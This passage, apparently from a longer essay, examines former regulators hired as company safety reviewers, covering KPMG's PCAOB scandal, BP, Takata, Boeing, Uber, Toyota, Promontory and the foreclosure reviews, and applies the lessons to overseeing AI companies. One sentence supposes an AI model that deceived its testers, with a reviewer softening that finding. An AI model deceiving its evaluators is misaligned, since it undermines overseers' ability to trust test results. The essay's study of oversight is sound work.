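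Courts threw out all of the criminal convictions. Wire fraud requires taking property, and a federal appeals court ruled in a separate case in 2022 that advance information about an agency's planned regulation was not property. In July 2023 the U.S. Attorney's Office (2023) asked the same court to send the KPMG case back to the trial court. The appeals court agreed in December so that the trial court could dismiss the case, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). The other four defendants also persuaded the court to vacate their convictions. Holder was the last, in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024), long after she had served her sentence.

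Middendorf's lawyer told Bloomberg Government that his client "never committed a crime" (*KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger*). The reversals depended on the meaning of property in fraud law and did not change the SEC's findings against the firm.

The timing that Hendricks and colleagues found suggests that most firms did not do what KPMG did. But the KPMG case shows a weakness in using inspection results to measure success, because anyone who looked only at KPMG's results would have thought that hiring from the PCAOB was working well.

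Inspection results can also improve because the inspectors change. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 20% of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2024, but in only 8% of those it inspected in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that the four firms' latest improvement was due to chance at one in 14,000. The article suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient, since the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

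If an AI company's models begin to pass more of the government's tests, outsiders will likewise need to know whether the tests stayed the same and how much the company knew about them in advance.

### Contracts and connections

Some of what former officials offer a company is unrelated to how well it manages risk. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) shows that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of Congress had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection to the senator.

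*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examines whether companies are more likely to win government contracts after hiring former officials. It traces the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018. About half of the companies had at least one such person who had worked for a federal agency. In an average year, a company had less than a 3% chance of winning a contract from any given agency that bought from its industry. In the year after a company hired someone who had recently left the agency, that chance was about 2.2 percentage points higher than it had been three or more years before the hire.

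Contracts increased only when the former official had left the agency within the previous two years. Those who had been out longer, typically 14 years, brought no extra contracts. Companies therefore gained up-to-date knowledge or connections, though the study doesn't show which.

Companies also won more contracts in the year before the hire, so the job may have been a reward. But the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Emery and Faccio compared these companies with similar ones that had made no such hire. It was also absent among presidential appointees who moved just after an election, although they had more power to do favours and good reason to want a new job. Companies may have hired the former officials to manage contracts they had recently won.

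The government seems to have paid for some of these gains. Of the contracts signed while a recent official held a top post at the company, 2.1% later rose in price, compared with 0.9% of other contracts, and the increases were larger. Emery and Faccio estimate the total extra cost at $27.5 billion. The effect was clearest in fixed-price contracts, which usually cover simpler work, so companies were not just hiring officials to handle unusually difficult projects.

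This estimate is less reliable than it looks because an earlier draft, Emery and Faccio (2021), found the opposite, that companies renegotiated contracts less often after hiring former officials. The draft covered 373,011 companies, most of them private, and counted anyone who had left government within three years. The published version uses a smaller sample, a stricter definition and presumably better methods, but other researchers need to confirm the result because it changed direction between drafts.

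The draft also included a test of fines that the published paper omits. Companies were much more likely than usual to receive a fine from an agency in the year they hired someone from it. Fines then returned to normal, but temporarily became more common again in the second year after the person left. The initial drop may have occurred because the former official improved the company's compliance or had useful contacts at the agency, or because a bad year had ended.

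Connections probably matter most when the official still works for the government. Emery and Faccio cite Heese (2022), who found signs that regulators were more lenient towards German companies with serving regulators on their boards. This finding is a reason to take recusals like Paul Christiano's seriously.

AI companies increasingly sell to governments, so the same former official could be valuable both as a safety reviewer and as a contact. If sales depend on that person's good relations with the company, the company has a financial reason to avoid disputes with them over safety. The reviewer has a similar reason if their pay reflects those sales. It is therefore better for different people to hold the two roles.

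### What the studies leave unmeasured

Air and road safety might be better comparisons for AI than banking or accounting, because a failure can kill people. But large companies may have too few directors and executives from air and road safety agencies for statistics to prove much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), Eckstein, Granov and Shillo counted 495 former government workers among the 6,430 directors and executives of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. The military supplied 83 of them and the Federal Reserve 65, while few or none came from the Federal Aviation Administration. Case histories, such as those of Boeing and the airbag maker Takata, can reveal more about what former officials did.

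The outcomes that researchers have measured are ones that companies, regulators or markets already record. Each can improve for reasons other than greater safety.

| Outcome | What happened after the hire | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share price (Shive and Forster) | Rose on the announcement | Investors expected favours or new business |
| Financial risk (Shive and Forster) | Fell within a quarter | The board had already decided to cut risk |
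| Inspection results (Hendricks and colleagues) | Improved the following year | The firm learned how to satisfy inspectors |
| Corrections to clients' accounts (Krishnan and colleagues) | Became rarer | Errors remained hidden |
| Fines (Emery and Faccio's draft) | Returned to normal after a peak | A bad year ended, or the agency became more lenient |
| Government contracts (Emery and Faccio) | Became more common | The company expected more government business and hired for it |

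None of these studies measured whether the former official told the company's leaders unwelcome things and stood by them when the leaders objected. That kind of candour is hard to infer from the outcomes in the table. A bank may become safer because its regulator forced it to, with no help from its new director. A director may also give a blunt warning that the rest of the board ignores, and the bank's record would then make the director look useless or complacent.

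The PCAOB's procedures suggest one way to measure whether a reviewer gives in to the company under review. An accounting firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to challenge the findings, which the PCAOB can then change before publication. The drafts are confidential, but CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends that the audit committees of the firms' clients ask what changed between the draft and the final report, and why. An AI company could let an independent outsider make the same comparison for a safety review. If serious findings disappeared after the company objected without offering new evidence, the reviewer probably gave in.

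## Reviews led by former officials in oil, aviation and cars

Case histories can sometimes show whether a former official told a company's leaders something they did not want to hear, which hiring statistics cannot. After fatal accidents, BP, Takata, Boeing and Uber each turned to a former official for a review or for advice on safety, and public investigators also examined all four companies. The investigators' findings give a rough idea of what each company's own reviewer found, missed or was not allowed to examine.

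### BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A major hydrogen fire followed in July and another serious incident in August. A week later, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2005) called on BP's directors to commission an independent panel to review the company's oversight of safety. This was the agency's first urgent recommendation in eight years, according to the *Statement of CSB Chairman Carolyn W. Merritt* (2005). The CSB investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, so BP could have refused, but it accepted at once.

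BP's chief executive appointed the panel's 11 members. The chair, James Baker, was a lawyer who had been secretary of state and secretary of the Treasury. Two others were also politicians. The remaining eight had different kinds of experience in industrial safety. They included an MIT professor of system safety, a trade union's refinery safety specialist, a former member of the CSB's board, and Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. The charter let the panel hire its own staff, lawyers and experts at BP's expense. Once BP had appointed the members, only the panel could remove one.

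The charter also limited the panel to assessing safety culture, management systems and corporate oversight at BP's five American refineries. The panel was not to "affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event", or to repeat the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion. These exclusions suited BP, which was facing lawsuits, but they left less of a gap because the CSB was already investigating the explosion.

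*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) describes the panel's access in unusual detail. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and examined over 340,000 pages of documents. No lawyer or other representative of BP attended the interviews with hourly workers, but BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers. The panel could not compel testimony and took no evidence under oath. BP withheld legally privileged documents, some personnel records and a few papers it called sensitive, although it described some of them orally. Nobody did a general search of the company's email.

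At four refineries, the panel's engineers spent two weeks checking whether BP followed its safety procedures in practice. At Whiting, in Indiana, they found abnormal pressure in the safety devices on a tower. Operators' logs had shown the problem in seven of the eight devices every quarter for two years. BP corrected it quickly once the engineers reported it. At Texas City, where the explosion had happened, BP asked the panel to rely on an audit that the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), already required. The panel agreed on condition that its own consultants could watch the auditors and do extra work if they saw a need.

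The panel also surveyed the workforce about process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks rather than slips and falls. It could find no suitable questionnaire, so it wrote one with 65 statements such as "workers don't bother to report minor process-related incidents". The survey was anonymous, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors replied. The panel thought that managers should pay particular attention wherever more than a quarter of answers were unfavourable. This was a higher standard than in an ordinary staff survey, where 60% favourable answers might look acceptable. Because no other company had used the questionnaire, the results could not show whether BP was worse than its competitors.

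BP could ask for factual corrections to the report, but the panel controlled the text, and the full report became public in January 2007. The panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five refineries, not just the one that had exploded. It thought BP had been wrong to take its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. It also faulted executives for not making sure that a working system for process safety existed, and the board for not making sure that the executives did so.

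The panel said, however, that it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety to save money, and that it had seen nothing to suggest that anyone had acted in bad faith. The CSB, which can issue subpoenas, finished its own investigation two months later. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* announced conclusions much like the panel's. The clearest difference is that the full CSB investigation also blamed cost-cutting and pressure to keep up production. The panel, which depended on BP's cooperation, could establish in great detail that safety was poor, but it could not settle the question about cost-cutting, which was the one most likely to embarrass senior executives.

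The agency did not treat this as a failing. Its *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* said the panel did its work in a "thorough, independent, and credible manner" and thanked BP for paying for it.

The panel expected attention to fade, so it asked the board to hire an independent monitor to report publicly on BP's progress every year for at least five years. BP's chief executive, John Browne, accepted the recommendations, including the monitor, but gave no timetable, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*. BP later appointed Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had sat on the panel, as the monitor. Because he had helped write the recommendations, he knew them thoroughly but was not well placed to notice if they were wrong.

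BP spent more than $1 billion over five years on rebuilding units, updating control systems and other improvements, and expanded its safety staff and training, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*. The CSB eventually closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the disaster as successfully completed, including all those addressed to BP. But some of the improvement came late. In October 2009, more than two years after the panel reported, OSHA proposed $87 million in fines for hazards at Texas City. OSHA said BP had promised in 2005 to fix many of them.

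### What Deepwater Horizon adds

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a BP well. The explosion killed eleven people, and the well leaked oil for almost three months. Critics have often cited the disaster as proof that the Baker panel failed.

The explosion is poor evidence about whether BP's refineries had become much safer by 2010. The panel had no mandate to look at offshore drilling. Another company, Transocean, owned and ran the rig, and a presidential commission blamed management failures at BP and two of its contractors.

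The disaster is stronger evidence about BP's leaders. The panel had traced the refineries' problems partly to the executives and directors in London who were also in charge of drilling. Its main lesson, that a low rate of minor injuries is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, applied to rigs as much as to refineries. Yet on the day of the accident, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting Deepwater Horizon partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work.

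A wider mandate might have brought the lesson to BP's offshore operations sooner, but the panel needed more than a year to examine five refineries and could not have examined every rig, pipeline and plant that BP owned with the same care. A better compromise might have been to limit the inspections to refineries but ask the panel which of its criticisms of head office applied elsewhere. AI companies face a similar choice about scope. A review of a company's released models could easily leave out those it is still testing internally, even though the same managers are responsible for both.

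### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese manufacturer, made airbag inflators that could explode and throw pieces of metal at drivers. By early 2016 the inflators had killed at least ten people. The company created its review panel in late 2014, when the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was pressing for wider recalls and congressional committees were asking questions. No agency had asked Takata for a panel, whereas the CSB had asked BP for one.

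Takata's chairman announced the review in a statement and chose Samuel Skinner, a former transportation secretary, to lead it. The chairman also hired two other former transportation secretaries, Rodney Slater and Norman Mineta, as special counsels to help "regain the public's trust". Skinner then appointed six other members, according to Aerossurance's *Airbag Explosions*. Three of them had run NHTSA, the US car safety regulator.

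Such experience can also create a conflict of interest. NHTSA did not open an investigation until ten years after the first inflator exploded in the United States. One of the panel's members had led the agency from 2001 to 2005, so an inquiry into how the defect went unnoticed for so long might have had to examine his own tenure.

The panel did not face that problem because its mandate did not cover past events. The Independent Takata Corporation Quality Assurance Panel (2016) stated that it "did not evaluate the products that prompted the current recalls" or the way Takata had made them. IndustryWeek's *Takata Told to Improve Quality Culture* (2016) likewise reported that finding out what had gone wrong was not part of the panel's job. Skinner's panel therefore did not rule on the cause of the explosions or the company's conduct. It concentrated on Takata's North American subsidiary.

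Others investigated why the inflators ruptured. Takata (2016) told NHTSA that moisture had degraded the propellant over years of changing temperatures. Orbital ATK, a rocket and munitions maker, separately studied the cause for the Independent Testing Coalition and published its conclusions in *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016). Dividing the work between engineers and a management panel was reasonable, but neither group was assigned to find out what Takata's managers had known.

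Takata promised to give the panel all the access it needed and to publish its report. The report came out after 12 months, and no public complaint suggests that Takata restricted the panel's access. The report included some pointed criticism. Associated Press' *Takata panel finds problems with its air bag quality processes* reported that Takata had no programme for finding faults in airbags once they were in cars. Takata also often let designs pass review with problems unresolved. According to Aerossurance's summary, Takata might invite about a hundred people to a design review and half a dozen would turn up. Quality staff could stop production but could not veto a design.

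The panel recommended that Takata make sure it recorded and reported its test results accurately. Aerossurance, a safety consultancy, pointed out that the panel did not explain why Takata needed such obvious advice.

In the same month, the Senate Commerce Committee minority staff published extracts from Takata's internal documents that pointed to the reason. In a 2005 memo, an engineer listed eight changes to test reports and called the results a "clear misrepresentation of the facts". According to a 2010 presentation, made after the recalls had begun, Takata's Japanese office had altered poor results for an experimental inflator and reported good ones to Honda. Takata replied that the altered data had no connection with the recalled airbags, that some of the emails were exaggerated, and that the experimental inflator never went into production.

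A year later the company pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*, Takata admitted to a scheme to deceive carmakers with false and manipulated test data "from 2000 through and including 2015". Skinner's panel had spent 2015 studying the company's current quality practices, so some of the fraud was still going on during its review. Excluding the past therefore only partly explains why the panel did not report the fraud. The false data may have been too old for the panel to come across, or the panel may have known more than it wrote, as its advice on test results suggests.

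Skinner said the panel expected Takata to report on its progress after about a year. By then the company was dealing with the guilty plea, which required it to hire a compliance monitor for three years. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2017. The panel's criticisms seem to have been sincere and mostly sensible, but a reader who relied on its report alone would have learned that Takata had weak procedures and not that managers had lied to its customers.

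### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Software that repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading contributed to both crashes.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chairman and chief executive, initiated the company's review in April 2019, according to Boeing (2019). A committee of Boeing directors conducted it, chaired by Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Boeing called the review independent, and the committee's members did not work for management. But Giambastiani had joined the board in 2009, before the company decided to build the MAX, so he was reviewing policies that had applied throughout his time as a director.

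The committee's instructions, quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, were to "confirm the effectiveness of our policies and processes" for safety and to recommend improvements. "Confirm" is an odd word after two crashes, though the committee evidently did not feel bound by it. Boeing has said little about the committee's access to people and documents, but the members were directors and could presumably ask for anything they wanted.

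After five months, Boeing (2019) published six recommendations but no findings, and did not say what the committee thought had gone wrong. The risk of lawsuits probably explains some of this omission. Shareholders later sued the directors for neglecting safety, and a published list of failures would have helped them. But outsiders had to guess at the problems from the recommendations. The committee recommended, for example, a safety organisation with the power to investigate "undue pressure" on employees, which suggests that it had heard about such pressure.

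The recommendations were still substantial. All of Boeing's engineers would report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of individual aircraft programmes. The chief engineer would also receive safety reports from every level. The new safety organisation would take charge of the Boeing employees who approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing accepted the proposals within days. It also set up a permanent board committee on safety, and Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Giambastiani would lead that too, alongside the head of an energy company and a former head of an airline. He therefore oversaw the changes he had recommended.

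In 2020, Congress required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and how the company handles the work it does for the FAA. The panel started in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. It held more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and studied seven surveys. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (FAA), contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

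Even this panel was restricted by the non-disclosure agreements its members signed with Boeing and the FAA. The agreements kept proprietary information out of the report and prevented members from using assistants to go through documents. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, and several panel members felt that staff treated the review as an audit to get through.

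The experts were in effect checking on what Giambastiani's committee had started, so the two reviews can be compared directly. Boeing employees who approve designs for the FAA now worked in a separate part of the company from the design engineers. The experts agreed that this made retaliation less likely, but found that managers could still punish these employees through pay and the rankings used for furloughs. Boeing had also produced a lot of material on safety management, but many employees could not explain it and doubted that it would last. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. In August 2023, during the experts' review, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation".

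Boeing's 2019 announcement described plans, so it could not have revealed any of this. But Boeing could have published the same kind of evidence later, for example by asking employees whether they felt safe reporting a problem and releasing the answers, as the Baker panel did. Overall, the expert panel concluded that it had not seen objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions.

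A few weeks before the experts reported, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. Within two weeks Boeing appointed another retired admiral, Kirkland Donald, to lead what it called an independent review of quality at its commercial aircraft business and its suppliers. He would be a special adviser to the chief executive and make recommendations to him and the board's safety committee. Donald had succeeded Bowman, of the Baker panel, as head of the navy's nuclear reactors, and Giambastiani was also a nuclear submariner. The nuclear navy's safety record makes its admirals natural candidates for this work. But as an adviser Donald could only make recommendations, without the kind of authority he had in the navy to shut down a reactor.

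Boeing does not appear to have published Donald's report. In May 2024 the company gave the FAA a plan for improving quality, which the agency had demanded within 90 days, but outsiders cannot tell which parts came from Donald. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX, which gave the company a much stronger reason to act than any adviser could.

In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the loss of the door panel on Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers. By that autumn the FAA was satisfied enough to let Boeing build more 737s each month and resume doing some of the final safety checks on new aircraft itself. The FAA's decision is better evidence of progress than Boeing's statements, but it doesn't show who inside the company was responsible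 for that progress.

### Uber's self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. Uber suspended its tests. In May it hired Christopher Hart to advise it on safety culture, though no regulator had required it to. Hart had chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) until 2017, and the NTSB was investigating the crash when Uber hired him.

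Hart was an adviser and did not lead a formal review. His terms and advice don't seem to have been made public. But in November 2018 Uber published a long safety report, along with summaries of an internal review and a law firm's review. It returned to public roads in Pittsburgh the following month.

The NTSB's findings of November 2019 make it possible to check whether Uber had changed the right things:

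| What the NTSB found | What Uber changed after the crash |
|---|---|
| The car carried one operator, since Uber had stopped using two | Put two people in each car |
| Uber rarely checked whether operators were paying attention | Monitored them in real time |
| Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving | Kept that braking on |
| The software delayed braking for a second after detecting an emergency | Removed the delay |
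| The unit had no safety division and an inadequate safety culture | Began to build a formal safety management system |

The match is close, and the NTSB's main recommendation to Uber was to finish the safety management system it had already begun. Of the four companies, Uber made the quickest and most specific changes, but Hart's influence on them is much harder to establish. Most of the faults were obvious within weeks of the crash, and Uber was formally assisting the NTSB's investigation, so it learned about the evidence long before the public did. There was also little time to see whether the changes worked, because Uber agreed to sell the unit in December 2020.

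In his next assignment, in 2019, Hart chaired an international group of aviation regulators that examined how the FAA had approved the 737 MAX. The FAA had asked for this review of its own work, and in October it published the group's full report, which criticised both the agency and Boeing. Hart brought the same experience and reputation to both jobs, but the terms were very different, and outsiders can read his conclusions about the FAA in detail while knowing almost nothing about his conclusions on Uber.

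### Toyota's former regulators

Some former officials help companies answer safety investigations instead of conducting them. In 2010, when Toyota was recalling millions of cars over reports that they accelerated by themselves, Bloomberg reported that former NHTSA employees working for the company had helped end at least four of the agency's inquiries. They were advocates who did not claim to be independent, so their knowledge of how NHTSA decided which complaints to pursue was useful to Toyota. US law makes aviation inspectors wait two years before doing similar work for companies they oversaw.

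Ending those inquiries may have been justified, since NASA engineers later searched for an electronic fault that could explain the acceleration and found none. But in 2014 Toyota admitted that it had misled the public about two mechanical causes, sticking pedals and badly fitting floor mats, and paid $1.2 billion.

Toyota also commissioned a more conventional review. As Aerossurance notes, Rodney Slater led a panel on the quality of its cars in North America, which reported in 2011. Three years later he was advising Takata. Nothing suggests that he went easy on Toyota to get that job. But even a retired cabinet secretary can expect more work after a review, because companies in trouble evidently keep hiring the same few people.

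### The cases compared

By the signs that outsiders can observe, the five reviews by former officials look very different from one another.

| Review | Scope | Access | Published | Power to stop work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, Baker panel | Safety at five US refineries, without assigning blame | Extensive, with some documents withheld | Full report | None | Heavy spending and a monitor, but OSHA still found serious hazards |
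| Takata, Skinner panel | Current quality practices, excluding the recalled airbags | Promised in full | Full report | None | Guilty plea and bankruptcy within a year and a half |
| Boeing, Giambastiani committee | Policies for designing aircraft | Not disclosed | Recommendations without findings | Yes, through the board | New reporting lines, though employees could still face retaliation |
| Boeing, Donald review | Quality in factories and at suppliers | Not disclosed | Apparently nothing | None | Improvements that the FAA was also demanding |
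| Uber, Hart's advice | Safety culture | Not disclosed | Nothing by Hart | None | Specific changes that matched the NTSB's findings |

Of the five reviews, the Baker panel's did best on access and publication, and it was the only one that a government agency had asked for. Most of the panel's members understood industrial safety. Baker's standing may have helped the panel criticise BP's board so openly, but a panel with the same charter, engineers and public backing might have been as open under a less famous chair.

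These reviews are also a biased sample. They are well known because they followed terrible accidents, and companies usually improve after such accidents, whoever advises them. Reviews that prevented a disaster rarely make the news, and neither do weak reviews at companies that avoided one by luck.

Major accidents are too rare for one company's later record to prove much about the quality of its review. Suppose a good review would cut the chance of a disaster over the next five years from 10% to 5%, a useless one would leave it at 10%, and an outsider thinks the two equally likely. Five years without a disaster should raise the outsider's confidence that the review was good only from 50% to 51%. Even a disaster should lower it only to 33%.

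## Reviews led by former officials for banks and drug makers

Only the final reports on BP, Takata and Boeing became public, so outsiders could compare them with the facts but could not see how the reviewers had arrived at their wording. More records are available for reviews of banks and drug makers, because bank regulators can demand a consultant's files and patients who sue can obtain internal documents. Such records exist for a review of a British bank's dealings with Iran, a review of American home foreclosures, and a former judge's report on the painkiller Vioxx. In each case the company under review paid for the work.

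### Promontory's drafts

Eugene Ludwig once ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that supervises national banks. He later founded Promontory Financial Group, a consulting firm whose staff included many former high-ranking regulators, according to National Law Review's *Understanding the Promontory Agreement* (2015). In March 2009, Standard Chartered hired Promontory for general advice on complying with US sanctions and dealing with regulators.

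In April 2010, as Standard Chartered was admitting to regulators that it had evaded sanctions, the bank's lawyers hired Promontory to find past payments that involved sanctioned countries or people. Promontory reported to New York's banking regulator during 2010 and 2011. It earned $54.5 million for the review and another $12.4 million for other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014, according to Zagaris (2016), a lawyer who summarised the regulator's later findings.

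The regulator relied partly on Promontory's work when it settled with Standard Chartered for $340 million in 2012. The settlement covered about 59,000 payments, worth some $250 billion, that the bank had handled for Iranian customers. A year later the regulator, by then called the Department of Financial Services, began to investigate Promontory. It collected thousands of documents and took sworn testimony from seven current and former employees.

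The department reported in August 2015 that Promontory had repeatedly made edits to "soften" and "tone down" its drafts, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers and sometimes unprompted. At the lawyers' request, it stopped calling one group of payments "potential violations" and instead described them as "payments with a US nexus" for which it had identified no exemption or potential violation. A managing director had the heading "New Potential Violations" changed to "Highlights of Changes". Promontory also left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing.

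None of these edits changed the number of payments, but a regulator facing a very large set of transactions relies on the reviewer's labels and headings to decide what to ask about next. The department found that some edits were meant to avoid further questions. The timelines also mattered because a single total cannot show whether violations became more common over several years, a pattern that suggests managers were ignoring or encouraging them.

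It is unclear whether franker reports would have led to a larger penalty in 2012. Standard Chartered paid a further $300 million in 2014, after a monitor found undisclosed failures in the bank's systems for spotting suspicious payments, but Zagaris's account does not connect those failures to Promontory's edits.

Promontory called the department's action "regulatory overreach" and said it was based on a handful of emails taken out of context. It said it had reviewed about 131,000 payments worth more than $590 billion, and that two years of investigation had found "no substantive errors". Export Law Blog's *NYDFS Disciplines Consulting Group for Engaging in Legal Analysis* also argued that the regulator had gone too far. Whether a payment violates sanctions is a legal question, so a consultant has good reason to listen to lawyers about what to call it. That is a fair defence of dropping the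 words "potential violations", though a weaker one when the lawyers work for the bank. It does not explain the missing timelines, which involved no legal judgement.

The department initially barred Promontory from seeing banks' confidential supervisory information, which a consultant needs for most work for a bank in trouble with its regulator. Promontory threatened to sue, and the two sides settled about two weeks later. Under the agreement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, the firm paid $15 million, a little over a quarter of its fee for the review. It agreed that for six months it would take no new work that required the confidential information. It also promised to document any change it made to a report at the suggestion of a client or a client's lawyers.

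In the settlement, Promontory conceded only that some of its actions "did not meet the Department's current requirements". The word "current" made this easier to sign, because the department wrote its model rules for consultants in 2013, after Promontory had finished its reports. Promontory did not admit that it had lacked independence, and its lawyer said it would not have settled if the agreement had used those words.

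Promontory's lawyer also accused the regulator of having its own revolving-door problem. Benjamin Lawsky, who had led the department during most of the investigation, had just left to start a consulting firm, which stood to gain if a competitor lost business. The accusation gives some reason to doubt that such a severe punishment was justified, but the documents still show that the edits were made.

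Firms without Promontory's government background have also softened reports for clients. Near the end of a similar review for the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) learned that the bank had told employees to strip revealing details from payment messages. PwC drafted a warning that it would have investigated more deeply had it known this earlier. At the bank's request, it replaced the warning with a statement that the instructions had not affected the completeness of the data. In 2014 PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension from consulting for banks that the department regulated. Its edit was worse than any of Promontory's because it reversed a conclusion about whether readers could rely on the review at all.

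A company has legitimate reasons to see a draft, such as protecting trade secrets or correcting factual errors, as BP could with the Baker panel. But in the two bank cases, the regulator who received the report could not tell that anyone had asked for changes. The same could easily happen in AI, where the vocabulary is less settled than in banking. For example, a reviewer could change a statement that a model had "deceived" its testers to say that it had "produced inconsistent outputs" without changing any number in the report.

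### Fourteen foreclosure reviews

In 2010 it emerged that American mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments and carry out foreclosures, had been signing legal documents without checking them. In April 2011, the OCC and other federal regulators ordered 14 servicers, most of them banks, to hire independent consultants to find borrowers who had lost money through errors in 2009 and 2010 foreclosures and recommend compensation. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible.

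*Foreclosure Review* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how the process was supposed to work. Borrowers who thought a servicer had harmed them could request a review, and more than 500,000 did. The consultants would also choose files themselves, taking every case in certain categories, such as borrowers in bankruptcy and members of the military, and samples from other groups of loans where errors seemed likely. If a sample contained errors, they would search for similar ones.

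For each loan, the consultants had to check whether the servicer could document who owned the loan, whether its fees were reasonable, and whether it had sold the home while still considering easier terms for the borrower. A file could run to more than 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions and another used 16,000. The regulators originally allowed 120 days for all the reviews.

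The reviews took far longer and cost far more than expected. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Outsourcing Accountability* (2013), Senator Sherrod Brown said that two of the seven consulting firms had expected to earn $5 million to $8 million. Together the seven received more than $2 billion. HousingWire cited reports that Promontory, whose clients included Bank of America, had received nearly $1 billion, and that Deloitte had received $465 million for its work for JPMorgan.

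PwC told the Senate it had earned about $425 million from three banks. That total left out its fourth client, ResCap, which was paying PwC an average of $7 million a month, according to American Banker's *Foreclosure Review Pays Consultant $4 for Each $1 to Homeowners*. PwC charged $235 an hour for junior staff and up to $630 for partners. An OCC official told American Banker that the servicers' costs were "not a motivating concern".

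### What the regulators' orders did not secure

The regulators wanted borrowers in similar situations to get similar results from all 14 servicers. But their sampling guidance did not specify the share of files in which consultants should expect to find errors. Consultants assumed 0% in eight of the reviews, 3% in three and 10% in three, so some sampled about 100 loans from each group and others about 370. GAO compared one consultant who would investigate further after finding a single error with another who would do so only after finding five.

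Whether borrowers got compensation could depend on this difference. Suppose 1% of a group of loans contained errors. A consultant who sampled 100 loans and investigated the group further if at least one had an error would have a 63% chance of doing so. The chance would fall to 31% if the consultant sampled 370 loans and required at least five errors. Both rules are defensible ways to test whether the error rate is above 3%, but a borrower's chances of compensation should not depend on which consultant the bank hired.

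By December 2012, the consultants for the 11 servicers that were about to settle had finished about 14% of the files they planned to review. According to GAO's later report, *Foreclosure Review* (2014), the share of borrowers who had suffered financial harm ranged from 0.6% to 23.9% among the servicers with more than a fifth of their files finished. Because the consultants had used different questions and samples, nobody could tell whether this 40-fold difference came from the servicers' conduct or the consultants' strictness.

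The consultants' independence was also weak, although the regulators had insisted on it. The servicers proposed their own consultants, and the regulators checked them for conflicts of interest. Daniel Stipano of the OCC told the Senate that the agency rejected firms that would have had to review their own earlier work or had represented the servicer in related negotiations. It did not reject firms just for having worked for the bank before, because most firms with enough staff had done so. The OCC had no written standards for consultants' independence. It dismissed one consultant over its independence in May 2012, a year after the orders.

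The regulators approved the contracts, had language added saying that the consultants took direction from regulators and not from the banks, and spoke with the consultants constantly. But these measures did not show whether the work was impartial. Treasury OIG's *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders* reported that the OCC had not comprehensively tested individual reviews to see whether the consultants were being objective and consistent. The OCC published the contracts but redacted the fees and the consultants' names and biographies.

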